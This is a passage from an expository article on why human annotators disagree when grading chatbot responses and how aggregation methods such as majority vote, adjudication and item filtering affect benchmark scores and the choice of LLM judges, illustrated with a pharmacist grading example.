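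Suppose, with invented numbers, that pharmacists who label the same answers twice match their own first label 90% of the time but match each other only 75% of the time. If their settled views were identical and only slips separated them, they would match each other 90% of the time as well. Let *s* be agreement with oneself, *p* agreement with a colleague, and *d* the share of answers on which two pharmacists' settled views differ. If slips are independent and equally common for everyone,

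*p* = (1 − *d*)*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)

The second term is needed because, when two people really disagree, a slip by one of them makes their labels match. Solving for *d* gives (0.90 − 0.75) / (2 × 0.90 − 1), or about 19%. Asking the pharmacists to be more careful would not reduce that 19%.

### Mistakes and inconsistency

Few studies of chatbot responses have the same person label the same item twice under the same conditions. HealthBench did not, so nobody can say how many of its disagreements would have disappeared if the physicians had looked again. Borgohain and Mariathas point to pathology for a sense of how many might. Jackson and colleagues (2017) had pathologists examine the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Elmore and colleagues (2015) had found 48% agreement between pathologists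 on such cases. The two studies measured agreement differently, but the similar figures suggest that much of the disagreement between pathologists could come from individual pathologists being inconsistent.

Asking the same annotator to judge a response twice does not catch every mistake, because a pharmacist who does not know about the kidney risk will approve the ibuprofen answer on both days.

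### Instructions, labels and formats

The choice of labels can create disagreement by itself. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines what chatbots do when a user tells them they are wrong. Two expert annotators read 100 of the replies. They agreed 97% of the time on whether the chatbot had apologised, but only 69% of the time (kappa 0.54) on whether it had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim.

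When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", kappa for the same annotations rose to 0.67. Merging labels can lower kappa, though never percent agreement, so the rise was not automatic. Much of the disagreement had been about when a softened claim counts as a modified one, which a developer can ignore if they only need to know whether the chatbot gave way.

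Annotators also agree more when a question concerns something visible in the text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts used 21 criteria from four rating schemes to assess 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The experts' median weighted kappa was 0.76 on whether the supporter tried to explore the other person's experiences, but 0.29 on whether the supporter communicated an understanding of them. Both criteria come from the same scheme and use the same three-point scale. An annotator can point to a question that the supporter asked, but has to infer whether a reply conveys understanding. How evenly the labels are distributed also affects weighted kappa, so it may account for part of the gap.

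Subasic and colleagues simplified their labels after paid pilot studies. Participants found a five-point scale for style confusing, so the researchers reduced it to three levels. Participants also struggled to say which of two reasonable turns was more reasonable. The researchers concluded that a turn either makes sense in a conversation or doesn't, so they switched to a yes-or-no question.

A stricter test of wording also keeps the annotator the same, which is easiest when the annotator is a language model. When Mao reran one of the models on the 90 astronomy questions with identical instructions, it gave the same label for 93% to 97% of them, with a kappa above 0.9. With instructions that meant the same but used different words, kappa fell to 0.68. When Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept every definition word for word, kappa fell to 0.57, and the model never chose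 the code for "posed but open". Its earlier answers had evidently depended partly on the connotations of the label names. The names might influence human annotators too, which a developer could check by giving them the codes.

Mao blames the set of labels, not the people who applied them, based on these results and the low agreement between the two human annotators. The experiment on wording supports this, but the human comparison is inconclusive because one annotator was a non-expert and the other was a professional team. A difference in knowledge or standards could also have caused the low agreement. A second professional team would have helped to separate these explanations.

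Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether the format of the question affects people's judgments by having students assess 720 pairs of responses in two ways, at different times and in a different order. The students rated each response separately, and they also saw both responses together and chose the better one or neither. The researchers then compared each student's direct choice with the preference implied by that student's ratings.

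A student's preferences in the two formats matched 60% of the time, about as often as those of two different students who both chose directly (59%). The difference in kappa was somewhat larger, at 0.50 for the same student across formats and 0.40 for different students. In only about 12% of cases did a student favour one response in one format and its rival in the other, and the remaining mismatches involved a tie. Because no student repeated a task in the same format, some of the mismatches may be ordinary inconsistency and not an effect of the format.

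The two formats also produced mostly different sets of disputed items. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 25%. They concluded that very few items are ambiguous regardless of format. That conclusion may be too strong, because if the two sets were unrelated, chance would produce an overlap of roughly 11% or more, so something about the items did affect disagreement in both formats. Similarly, crowd workers in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disagreed more about texts that other coders had already disagreed about. With only two students per item, many contentious items would also have been missed because the two happened to agree.

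### Questions with missing details

The customer who asked about ibuprofen did not say which blood pressure tablets they took, how much ibuprofen they wanted to take or whether they had kidney disease. Each pharmacist therefore has to make assumptions. One may imagine a healthy adult with a headache, and another an elderly patient on several drugs. They can then disagree about the answer even though they would agree on what to tell each of these patients.

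HealthBench offers some of the best evidence for this cause, because a separate group of physicians had already sorted many of its conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often annotators disagreed in each category.

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
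| Only medical uncertainty that more information would not resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed twice as much when information was missing, but neither more nor less when the medical evidence was unsettled. Perhaps physicians who don't know the right treatment can still agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty.

If the cases with missing information had had the same rate of disagreement as those with no uncertainty, the overall rate would have fallen from about 19% to 13%, a drop of almost a third. Borgohain and Mariathas note that these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but a factor can matter to the overall rate even if it poorly predicts whether two particular people will disagree about a particular case.

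The calculation assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement, but vague conversations might differ from clear ones in other ways. For example, people with complicated problems might describe them less clearly. Researchers could test this assumption by adding the missing details to half of the vague conversations and having physicians grade the responses again.

### Different standards and different knowledge

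People can want different things from a response even when the instructions are clear and the question is complete. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the professionals in GDPval often considered style, formatting and appearance as well as correctness. One accountant may prefer the spreadsheet with the right total, while another prefers the one formatted well enough to send to a client. HealthBench lists differences in risk tolerance, communication style and perceived severity among the likely reasons that physicians disagree.

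Little of the disagreement arises because some annotators are consistently stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's labels to differences in physicians' general leniency, 15.8% to differences between the criteria, and the remaining 81.8% to everything else. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual records changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer would not fix disagreement by dismissing a few harsh graders.

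The physicians may still have had different standards. One might be strict about emergencies and another about tone, but both would look equally lenient overall if these habits cancelled out. These habits are part of *c*, which the 2.4% doesn't capture because it measures *r*. HealthBench can't separate *c* from *e* because no physician graded a case twice and most cases had only two physicians.

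The 81.8% is also larger than the share of variation that comes from disagreement, because it includes differences between responses where both physicians could see that one response met the criterion and another did not. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two labels differ. That rate was about 0.22, so the variance within cases was about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement between physicians therefore accounts for about 60% of the variation, and differences between responses that the physicians agreed on account for a little over 20%.

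The effects of knowledge and standards are hard to separate because experts differ from other people in both. In the astronomy study, both annotators read the same abstracts, but the non-expert's labels barely matched anyone else's. Mao suggests that people who know more about a field are more sceptical about whether a paper has settled a question, which would mean that knowing more had changed the standard they applied.

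Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that it made a difference whether physicians were working within their specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases he or she had graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect. A direct test of whether knowledge matters would give all the annotators the relevant facts and have them label the answers again. If pharmacists still disagreed about the ibuprofen answer after reading the official safety information, ignorance of the risk would not be the reason.

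### Confident wording and shared mistakes

These causes make annotators disagree, but other influences lead them to agree on a wrong label. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study of chatbot responses, showed that a confident tone can do this. Several models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or did not specify a tone. Crowd workers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding those in which the model refused to help.

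| Tone of the response | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported fewer errors as the tone became more confident, while the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, too few to show that assertive responses were less accurate. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between the two groups is much clearer, since the crowd workers reported errors in assertive responses at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

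Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment with the same kind of crowd workers, over 97% of deliberately mismatched responses received a lower rating than the genuine response beside them, so most people were paying attention. The instructions told annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but checking takes effort, and a confident tone may make it seem unnecessary. The researchers combined the labels by majority vote, which may have added to the problem because an annotator who found an error could be outvoted.

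The crowd workers also shared a habit of marking mismatched responses as factually wrong more often than the others. These responses had been written for different requests, which made them irrelevant but no less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of a response and let it affect their answers to specific questions. Annotators who share that impression would then agree that a response contains errors when it doesn't.

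The models in this experiment, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are long out of date, and their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But later research suggests the effect is still worth watching for. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that more capable models also express more confidence. The crowd workers in Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, described earlier, were similarly poor at judging replies that took the user's side.

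### Do experts agree more than crowd workers?

Experts can agree less than crowd workers and still produce better labels, although developers often assume that experts will agree more because they know the right answer. For example, ten crowd workers who have never heard of the kidney risk would all pass the ibuprofen answer, while three pharmacists who know about it could disagree about whether an occasional tablet calls for a warning. A fair test therefore has to give both groups the same items and questions, and measure accuracy as well as agreement.

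Experts have usually been more reliable than crowd workers on the same items. Kumar and colleagues had crowd workers rate the conversations that their three experts had assessed, and found the experts more reliable. The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58 across the 21 criteria. Crowd workers came only slightly closer to the experts on criteria where the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.17), so a developer can't assume that a question is safe to give to crowd workers just because experts agree on it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, too, crowd workers agreed with the original human coders less than those coders agreed with each other, on both the more and the less reliable tasks.

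Some of this advantage may come from working conditions rather than expertise. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers on short tasks tended not to read complex guidelines, so adding detail did not improve agreement. An expert who has time to study the instructions has an advantage even on questions that need no special knowledge. To measure the effect of knowledge alone, a developer would have to give both groups the same training and time.

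Agreement also varied widely between questions, which the average does not show. Across Kumar and colleagues' criteria, weighted kappa between experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84. Chi and colleagues had two clinically trained annotators assess the same 60 replies, and their weighted kappa was 0.80 for whether a reply soothed the person and 0.69 for whether it offered a new way of seeing the problem. For endorsement it was only 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The crowd workers in that study also often missed endorsement. A developer who hired experts for that reason would probably get more accurate labels, but would still need to find out why the two experts disagreed.

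## What is gained and lost by enforcing agreement?

Developers usually want one label per test case, so most projects include steps to increase agreement. These include written guidelines and qualification tests before labelling, and votes, discussions and the removal of disputed cases afterwards. All of these steps can remove mistakes, but they can also remove real differences of opinion, and the finished dataset doesn't show which were removed.

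### Guidelines, pilot rounds and qualification tests

Annotators use guidelines to decide borderline cases. If the pharmacy chain decides that any answer about ibuprofen must mention the kidney risk, the three pharmacists no longer have to judge that for themselves, and all three will fail the answer. The chain is entitled to make that decision, but the labels will no longer show how many of the pharmacists would otherwise have passed the answer.

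*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents, which act through software tools, handle risky requests. In one case, a user wants the devices in a home switched off, but the refrigerator and the security camera should stay on. The instructions for the LLM judges define safe and unsafe actions in advance. An action that is merely worse than the best one counts as safe, while a harmful action counts as unsafe even if the agent only partly completes it.

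A pilot round shows where definitions fail, and it can also reveal faults in the test cases. Shang and colleagues held three rounds of human checks before they generated the final cases. Six researchers inspected 45 early prototypes, eight reviewers checked cases from five subject areas, and three reviewers audited 15 complete scenarios. Many cases were variations meant to change only one thing about an original, such as how many people an action affected. The reviewers found that several risk factors sometimes changed together, and that the agent's earlier steps sometimes no longer fitted the edited story. The team then sharpened the definitions and changed how it produced the variations.

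Annotators can disagree even when they have good definitions. Shang and colleagues' annotators could see the full definitions on screen while they worked. All three annotators agreed on 83% of the items about whether an action was safe, 70% of those about what kind of action it was, and only 50% of those about how well the agent's written reasoning recognised the risk.

A qualification test checks whether candidates can do the work before they start. Subasic and colleagues, for example, hired only scriptwriters who had passed a paid trial. A test for annotators risks selecting for opinions as well as skill. Suppose 60% of pharmacists would pass the ibuprofen answer and 40% would fail it. If the developer includes this answer in the test, marks "pass" as correct and requires a perfect score, everyone in the 40% will be excluded. The remaining pharmacists will then agree about similar answers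 because the developer selected for that opinion. A fairer test would use only questions whose answers follow from the guidelines or a reliable reference work.

### Hidden check items

Once labelling begins, a developer can mix in items with known answers to catch people who guess or rush. Suppose there are ten such items, each with two possible labels, and the developer dismisses anyone who gets fewer than nine right. A person who guesses at random has about a 1% chance of staying. A careful annotator who gets 95% of easy items right has a 91% chance, so the developer will lose about one careful annotator in twelve. If the developer requires only eight correct answers, 99% of careful annotators will stay, but so will 5% of the guessers.

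The check items should include enough bad answers. If eight of the ten are good, someone who passes everything without reading will score eight. Each item should also have a key that nobody could reasonably dispute. If the developer used the ibuprofen answer as a check item with "pass" as the key, 40% of pharmacists would look inattentive for giving their honest opinion.

Check items can also test annotators as a group. Subasic and colleagues mixed in random lines and paraphrases, and annotators gave the random lines the lowest marks and the paraphrases the highest, as they should have. The researchers also capped each annotator at 2,000 of the more than 30,000 continuations, which limited the effect of any one person's habits.

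Passing such checks suggests that annotators are paying attention, but harder items may need more than attention. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study recognised almost all of the deliberately mismatched responses but reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found.

### Majority vote

Majority voting works well when annotators make independent mistakes about a question with one right answer. Suppose each of three annotators finds the right label 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%.

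Suppose that no single label is right, and that 60% of pharmacists would pass an answer while 40% would fail it, all for considered reasons. If three pharmacists are chosen at random as annotators, the probability that at least two would fail the answer is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. The majority label will therefore be "fail" about 35% of the time, even though most pharmacists would pass the answer. Whichever label wins, it hides the disagreement within the profession.

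| Result with three annotators | One right label, each annotator 80% accurate | Real 60/40 division |
|---|---|---|
| The majority chooses the right label, or the more common view | 89.6% | 64.8% |
| All three agree | 52% | 28% |
| All three agree on the wrong label, or on the less common view | 0.8% | 6.4% |

A single two-to-one split doesn't show which situation the developer is in, because such splits happen 48% of the time in one and 72% in the other. The reasons annotators give are more informative. Outvoting the dissenting pharmacist corrects a mistake if the pharmacist misread the dose, but overrules a professional judgement if the pharmacist wanted a kidney warning.

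More annotators would make the vote more accurate in the first situation but could make the overall score more misleading in the second. With a very large panel, the vote would always match the more common view. If pharmacists split 60/40 in favour of passing each of 100 answers, the chatbot would score 100%, although the average pharmacist would pass only 60 of them.

### Adjudication

In adjudication, someone with more time or knowledge decides the disputed cases. When each annotator is 80% accurate, three of them split on 48% of the answers. If a senior pharmacist who is right 95% of the time decides the split cases, the final labels are right 0.512 + 0.48 × 0.95 = 96.8% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote. The senior pharmacist never sees the 0.8% of answers on which all three annotators make the same mistake.

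When pharmacists really are divided 60/40, adjudication makes the chatbot's score depend mostly on which senior pharmacist the developer appoints. Annotators will split on 72% of the answers, and the senior pharmacist's view will decide all of these. If he or she would fail such answers, 78% of the final labels will be "fail", compared with 6% if he or she would pass them.

Developers can lose less information when enforcing agreement by keeping the original labels. In Shang and colleagues' project, three people from a pool of six labelled each item separately, without seeing the LLM judges' labels. Of the 243 items in the final set, 165 had three matching labels, 67 had a majority and 11 had three different labels. Reviewers then settled the cases still unresolved, but stored their decisions separately and left the annotators' labels unchanged.

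Keeping the original labels allowed the researchers to report how reliable the human labels were. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time on whether an action was safe. The most common verdict of five LLM judges matched the final human label 78.6% of the time. If the reviewers had overwritten the original labels, the annotators would have appeared to agree perfectly, and nobody could have checked how much of the final dataset depended on the reviewers' decisions.

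### Discussion to consensus

Annotators can also settle disputes among themselves. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used this method to rate how demanding test questions are. Their 18 scales run from 0 to "5 or above" and cover areas such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings describe questions, but the procedure would also suit a model's answers.

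Five of the researchers shared 900 items, and three people rated each item separately. They then held what they called a Delphi consensus meeting. If the highest and lowest ratings for an item were at least two levels apart, they discussed it until they agreed. If the gap was smaller, a majority vote decided. The vote could not tie, because three whole-number ratings at most one level apart must include two that match. Ratings of 1, 1 and 3 went to discussion even though a vote would have produced a 1, so the person who gave the 3 had a chance to persuade the others.

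The meetings showed that annotators had originally disagreed for several reasons. Some annotators, mainly those who did not use English every day, had misunderstood terms. Some questions required knowledge that the annotators lacked. Cultural differences affected other ratings, especially on some of the knowledge scales. In a few cases, annotators could not explain their own ratings, perhaps because they had been tired, as rating 50 items on one scale usually took 30 to 60 minutes.

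Discussion among annotators works well when they disagree because they misunderstood a term, or because some lack knowledge that another annotator in the group has. It works less well for cultural differences, because the group must either choose one culture's answer or agree on a compromise that nobody would have given alone.

Zhou and colleagues found the meetings useful, but their figures don't show how much more accurate the ratings became. They measured agreement with an index called *r*WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if people used every level equally often. A value of 1 means the ratings are identical. The index averaged 0.83 among the annotators before the meetings, and 0.86 between the ratings agreed at the meetings and those of the language model GPT-4o. The two figures compare different raters, so the difference between them doesn't measure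 improvement. GPT-4o could also share some of the annotators' mistakes.

People in a meeting may also defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The original Delphi method reduces this risk by collecting opinions anonymously over several rounds. A developer who prefers a meeting can at least keep everyone's first ratings and check whether the same person usually prevails.

### Discarding disputed items

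Some developers remove disputed items. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots that remember a user's preferences ignore them when they don't suit the situation. For example, a user may enjoy jokes and emojis in everyday chat but not want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each preference suited each situation. All three agreed on 94.3% of the candidate preferences, and the team removed the other 5.7%.

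The team also cut the number of situations from 49 to 39, removing those where people might reasonably disagree. One of these was a message to an ex-partner about shared responsibilities, where the right tone depends on the relationship. The annotators had favoured clear-cut preferences from the start, so the 94.3% agreement is probably higher than a developer would find in ordinary conversations.

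Excluding borderline cases makes it harder to blame the models' errors on differences in taste. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the preferences that it should have left out, and GPT-5.2 applied 41%. But a model that did well on the test could still write a terrible message to an ex-partner. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not fully capture informal or socially delicate situations.

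#### The argument about hard cases

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, gave a more general reason for setting hard cases aside. In the simplest version of their model, annotators all label easy items correctly and in effect toss a coin for hard ones. A system's score on the hard items is then mostly luck, and including them could make the worse of two systems score higher. The researchers therefore recommended testing systems on items that annotators agree about, and estimating how many hard items remain among them.

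Some hard items remain because annotators who guess sometimes choose the same label. Suppose that 20% of items are hard, and that annotators choose between two labels at random on those items. Two annotators will agree on half of the hard items, which will then make up 11% of all the items they agree on. With three annotators the figure is 6%, and with five it is 1.5%. If all the disagreement in Yoon and colleagues' study came from random guessing, about 7.6% of the original preferences were hard, and about 2% of those that survived had labels that depended on chance. A difference of one or two percentage points between models would then be weak evidence that one is better.

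The argument for enforcing agreement is strongest when annotators are guessing. If pharmacists are divided 60/40 because they weigh a risk differently, their labels contain information about the answer, and the developer loses it by discarding the item. Requiring three pharmacists to agree doesn't remove all such items either, because they will agree by chance on 28% of them. In nearly a quarter of those cases, all three will hold the less common view, and the label will look as reliable as any other.

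#### How filtering makes a test easier

Items that annotators disagree on tend to be hard for models too, so removing them raises scores. Subasic and colleagues measured how often LLM judges matched the most common label from five human annotators, and grouped the results by how many annotators had agreed.

| Human agreement | Judge using yes or no | Judge using a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
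| Two of five | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

The researchers kept the disputed items, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of removing them. All five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items. If that share applies to both judges, the yes-or-no judge matched the most common label on about 80% to 83% of all items, and the five-point judge on about 41% to 44%. Keeping only the unanimous items would have raised these scores to 93% and 63%, without either judge becoming any better.

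Judges score lower on disputed items partly because the human labels are less reliable there. A perfect judge would score only 89.6% against majority labels that were right 89.6% of the time. When every item has one right answer, the unanimous items may therefore give a fairer picture of a judge's ability on clear cases, but they don't show how it will perform on the full range of conversations.

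Developers can also inflate a score by selecting items on which the LLM judges agree with each other. Shang and colleagues' five judges were unanimous on 86 items, and their verdict matched the final human label on 84 of these, or 97.7%. On the 140 items where only a majority of the judges agreed, the verdict matched about 64% of the time. This gap is a good reason to accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to people. But the 97.7% figure overstates the judges' accuracy on the whole test, which was 76.5% even after the researchers excluded 17 items on which the judges had tied.

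Removing disputed items can also make it harder to compare two good versions of a chatbot. The professionals in GDPval disagreed more about the work of stronger models, so the disputed items may be the ones on which good versions differ. If both versions handle nearly all the remaining items correctly, the test can't show which is better.

#### Removing items for a reason

A developer can avoid some of these problems by removing only faulty items. Shang and colleagues dropped eight of the 251 items they had sampled and gave a reason for each. Disagreement over four of them exposed badly written scenarios that contained no clear request from the user, so the team removed those scenarios, and others with the same fault, from the benchmark. The other four items had more than one defensible label, so the problem may have been the requirement for a single label rather than the test cases.

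An automatic filter can't always tell a faulty item from a good one. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate 21,996 questions for ambiguity, objectivity and the accuracy of their official answers. For each of the three ratings, a researcher reviewed a sample of 50 questions that had received the lowest score. The researcher agreed that 70% of the supposedly ambiguous questions were ambiguous, disagreed about 22% and was unsure about the rest. For supposedly wrong answers, the researcher agreed with 32% of the ratings, disagreed with 6% and was unsure about 62%. The team then removed every question with the lowest score on any of the three ratings, which was 16% of the total. The filter probably removed many faulty questions, but it also removed some good ones, and one person's review wasn't enough to determine how many.

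### How a single label can favour the wrong LLM judge

The choice of label also affects which LLM judge a developer trusts. The usual check compares a judge's verdicts with one human label per item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues showed in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that this can favour the wrong judge when several ratings are defensible. They call this situation "indeterminacy", and later published the work as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

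Suppose all three pharmacists think that either a pass or a fail would be reasonable for the ibuprofen answer. The form allows only one choice, and they all choose "pass". One LLM judge also rates both labels as reasonable but chooses "fail". A second judge has no information about the kidney risk and chooses "pass". Scoring the judges against the pharmacists' labels marks the second judge right and the better-informed first judge wrong. The second judge will then miss the danger in a later answer where it is serious.

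The problem is that a forced choice combines two things, what people consider reasonable and how they choose when they could go either way. If nobody makes a mistake,

*f* = *x* + *yt*

where *f* is the share of people who choose "fail", *x* is the share who accept only "fail", *y* is the share who accept both labels, and *t* is the chance that someone who accepts both will choose "fail".

Suppose 30% of pharmacists choose "fail" when they must pick one label. It may be that 30% accept only "fail" and nobody accepts both labels. It may also be that 20% accept only "fail", 30% accept both, and a third of the latter choose "fail". The share who consider "fail" reasonable is 30% in the first case and 50% in the second, but the recorded labels are identical. Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices can't distinguish such cases, even when nobody makes a mistake. They propose adding an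 option for people who consider both labels reasonable, or letting annotators select every label they would accept.

In simulations, choosing a judge model by its agreement with a single human label per item was unreliable when people and judges tended to resolve ambiguous items in opposite directions. Annotators' careless mistakes usually did less harm, even at an error rate of 30%, because every judge was measured against the same flawed labels.

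Guerdan and colleagues also tested five language models on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The available data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so nobody knows how many of the raters in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic". They therefore tried several assumptions about that number. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label, and calculated how often each model's decision to allow or remove a comment would match the raters' decision.

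| Assumed share of the "not toxic or hard to say" group who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 always ranked first of the five models when compared with majority labels, and it was the best choice as long as the assumed share was 20% or less. At 30%, its decisions matched the raters' on 55% of comments, a rate about 34% lower than Mistral Small's 84%.

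Keeping the full distribution of labels did not guarantee a good choice either. One method of comparing distributions selected Mistral Small under every assumption, even the one under which it matched the raters only 6% of the time. The models are old, and the 34% depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm. The more lasting result is that the best judge changed with the assumption, although the comments and the recorded human labels stayed the same. A developer who had let annotators mark both labels as reasonable would have known which row of the table applied.

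### When to use one label and when to keep the distribution

The case for a single label is strongest when there is a fact or a rule to apply. If the official safety information warns against combining ibuprofen with certain tablets, an answer that denies the risk is wrong, however many pharmacists approve it. Recording that 60% of them passed it may help the pharmacy chain train its staff, but the chatbot should not get 60% of a point for it. Likewise, once the chain has decided that every such answer needs a warning, an annotator who ignores that policy has made a mistake, even if they have good reasons to dislike it.

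Release decisions also need a definite answer, because the chain must either release the new version to customers or not, and somebody has to take responsibility for that. A clear standard lets the developer explain why one version passed and another failed, and lets an outsider check the decision.

The case for keeping the label distribution is strongest when people want different things from an answer. Some customers like a short reply and others want every precaution explained. If 60% prefer the short reply, a majority vote will always label it correct, and a developer who uses those labels to improve the chatbot will gradually make all its answers short, which the other 40% dislike. With the full distribution, the developer could see the division and offer both styles.

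Keeping the distribution of labels also lets a developer reward a judge for recognising that people are divided. Suppose a judge estimates the chance that a pharmacist will pass an answer, and the developer scores it by the squared difference between that estimate and each pharmacist's label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If 60% of pharmacists pass the answer, a judge that estimates 60% will have an average penalty of 0.24, and a judge that is certain of a pass will have a penalty of 0.40. If the developer used only the majority label of "pass", the overconfident judge would have no penalty.

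A developer who keeps the full distribution of labels can still make a firm decision later. A majority vote fixes the threshold at 50%, which treats both kinds of error as equally serious. Suppose that releasing a harmful answer is four times as bad as withholding a good one, and that the share of pharmacists who fail an answer is a fair estimate of the chance that it is harmful. The developer should then withhold the answer when that share is above 20%. A developer who had kept only the majority label couldn't apply this rule.

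But a distribution can also make ordinary mistakes look like meaningful differences. With three pharmacists, a 20% threshold withholds any answer that at least one of them fails. If each pharmacist is right 80% of the time, that rule would reject 49% of good answers. The developer therefore needs to know why the pharmacists disagreed before deciding how to use their labels.

The developer's safest option is to store each annotator's label and reason, along with the final decision, who made it and the rule or evidence behind it. The developer can then report one score for all items and another for the undisputed ones. In the ibuprofen case, the safety information can settle whether the risk exists, and the chain's policy can settle whether an answer must mention it. Pharmacists may still disagree about how prominent the warning should be, and the chain would lose useful information if it reduced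 their opinions to a single label.

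## How many annotators does a test set need?

A developer who can pay for 1,000 labels could get one label for each of 1,000 answers, or have 20 people each label the same 50. Labelling *N* items *K* times each takes *N* × *K* labels, so with a fixed budget, more labels per item mean fewer items. Korn and Welty (2026) report in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most researchers use one to five annotators per item, and argue that this is often too few. The best number depends on whether the same people label every item and on what the developer wants to measure.

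### The error in an average score

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers pharmacists would pass. It picks *N* answers and *K* pharmacists at random, and every pharmacist labels every answer. The variance of the average score is then

item variance / *N* + annotator variance / *K* + residual variance / (*N* × *K*)

The item variance comes from differences in quality between answers, the annotator variance comes from differences in leniency between annotators, and the residual variance comes from the settled views and slips described earlier. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

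The table uses illustrative variances of 0.10 for items, 0.02 for annotators and 0.13 for the residual. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a pass/fail label when half of all labels are passes. The last column shows the result if the chain used new pharmacists for every answer.

| Labels per answer (*K*) | Answers (*N*) | Standard error, same pharmacists throughout | Standard error, new pharmacists for each answer |
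|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.142 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.068 | 0.064 |

With one pharmacist for all 1,000 answers, the score would typically be off by 14 percentage points, almost entirely because of that person's leniency. Adding pharmacists averages out their leniency but leaves fewer answers in the test set, and beyond a certain point this increases the error overall. The best number of pharmacists, *K*, is √(budget × annotator variance / item variance), or about 14 here. The developer doesn't need exactly 14, since the standard error there is 5.4 percentage points, hardly better than at 20.

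If each answer goes to new pharmacists, one label per answer is best, because 1,000 different people still contribute to the score. Few developers could recruit that many, but they can spread a smaller group across more answers. If 20 pharmacists each label a separate set of 50 answers, the standard error is 0.035, compared with 0.056 if all 20 label the same 50. The number of people who take part therefore matters separately from the number who label each answer. Single labels don't show disagreement, so the developer should still give some answers to several pharmacists.

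### Comparing two models

Developers often care less about a model's exact score than about which of two models is better. If the same pharmacists grade both versions of the chatbot, their general leniency cancels out. A pharmacist who passes 15 percentage points more answers than average does so for both versions, and the difference between the versions stays the same. (This fails at the extremes, since someone who passes everything can't show any difference.)

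Question difficulty also cancels out when two models are tested on the same items. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves that this gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but that a developer who wants one model's average score should use each label on a new item.

A preference for one model's style doesn't cancel out. Suppose the new version gives shorter answers, which some pharmacists like and others dislike. If these preferences make the measured difference vary across pharmacists with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error with three pharmacists is at least 10/√3, or 5.8 points, even with a million answers. With 25 pharmacists, that minimum falls to 2 points.

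Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own test set. Eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5, producing 6,960 ratings. The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. These differences in leniency did not affect the ranking, because everyone had rated every model. But one annotator gave an extra 0.33 points for each additional emoji, while another gave 0.09 and the third showed no clear preference for longer summaries. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third overall, but removing one annotator moved it to first and removing a different one moved it to last.

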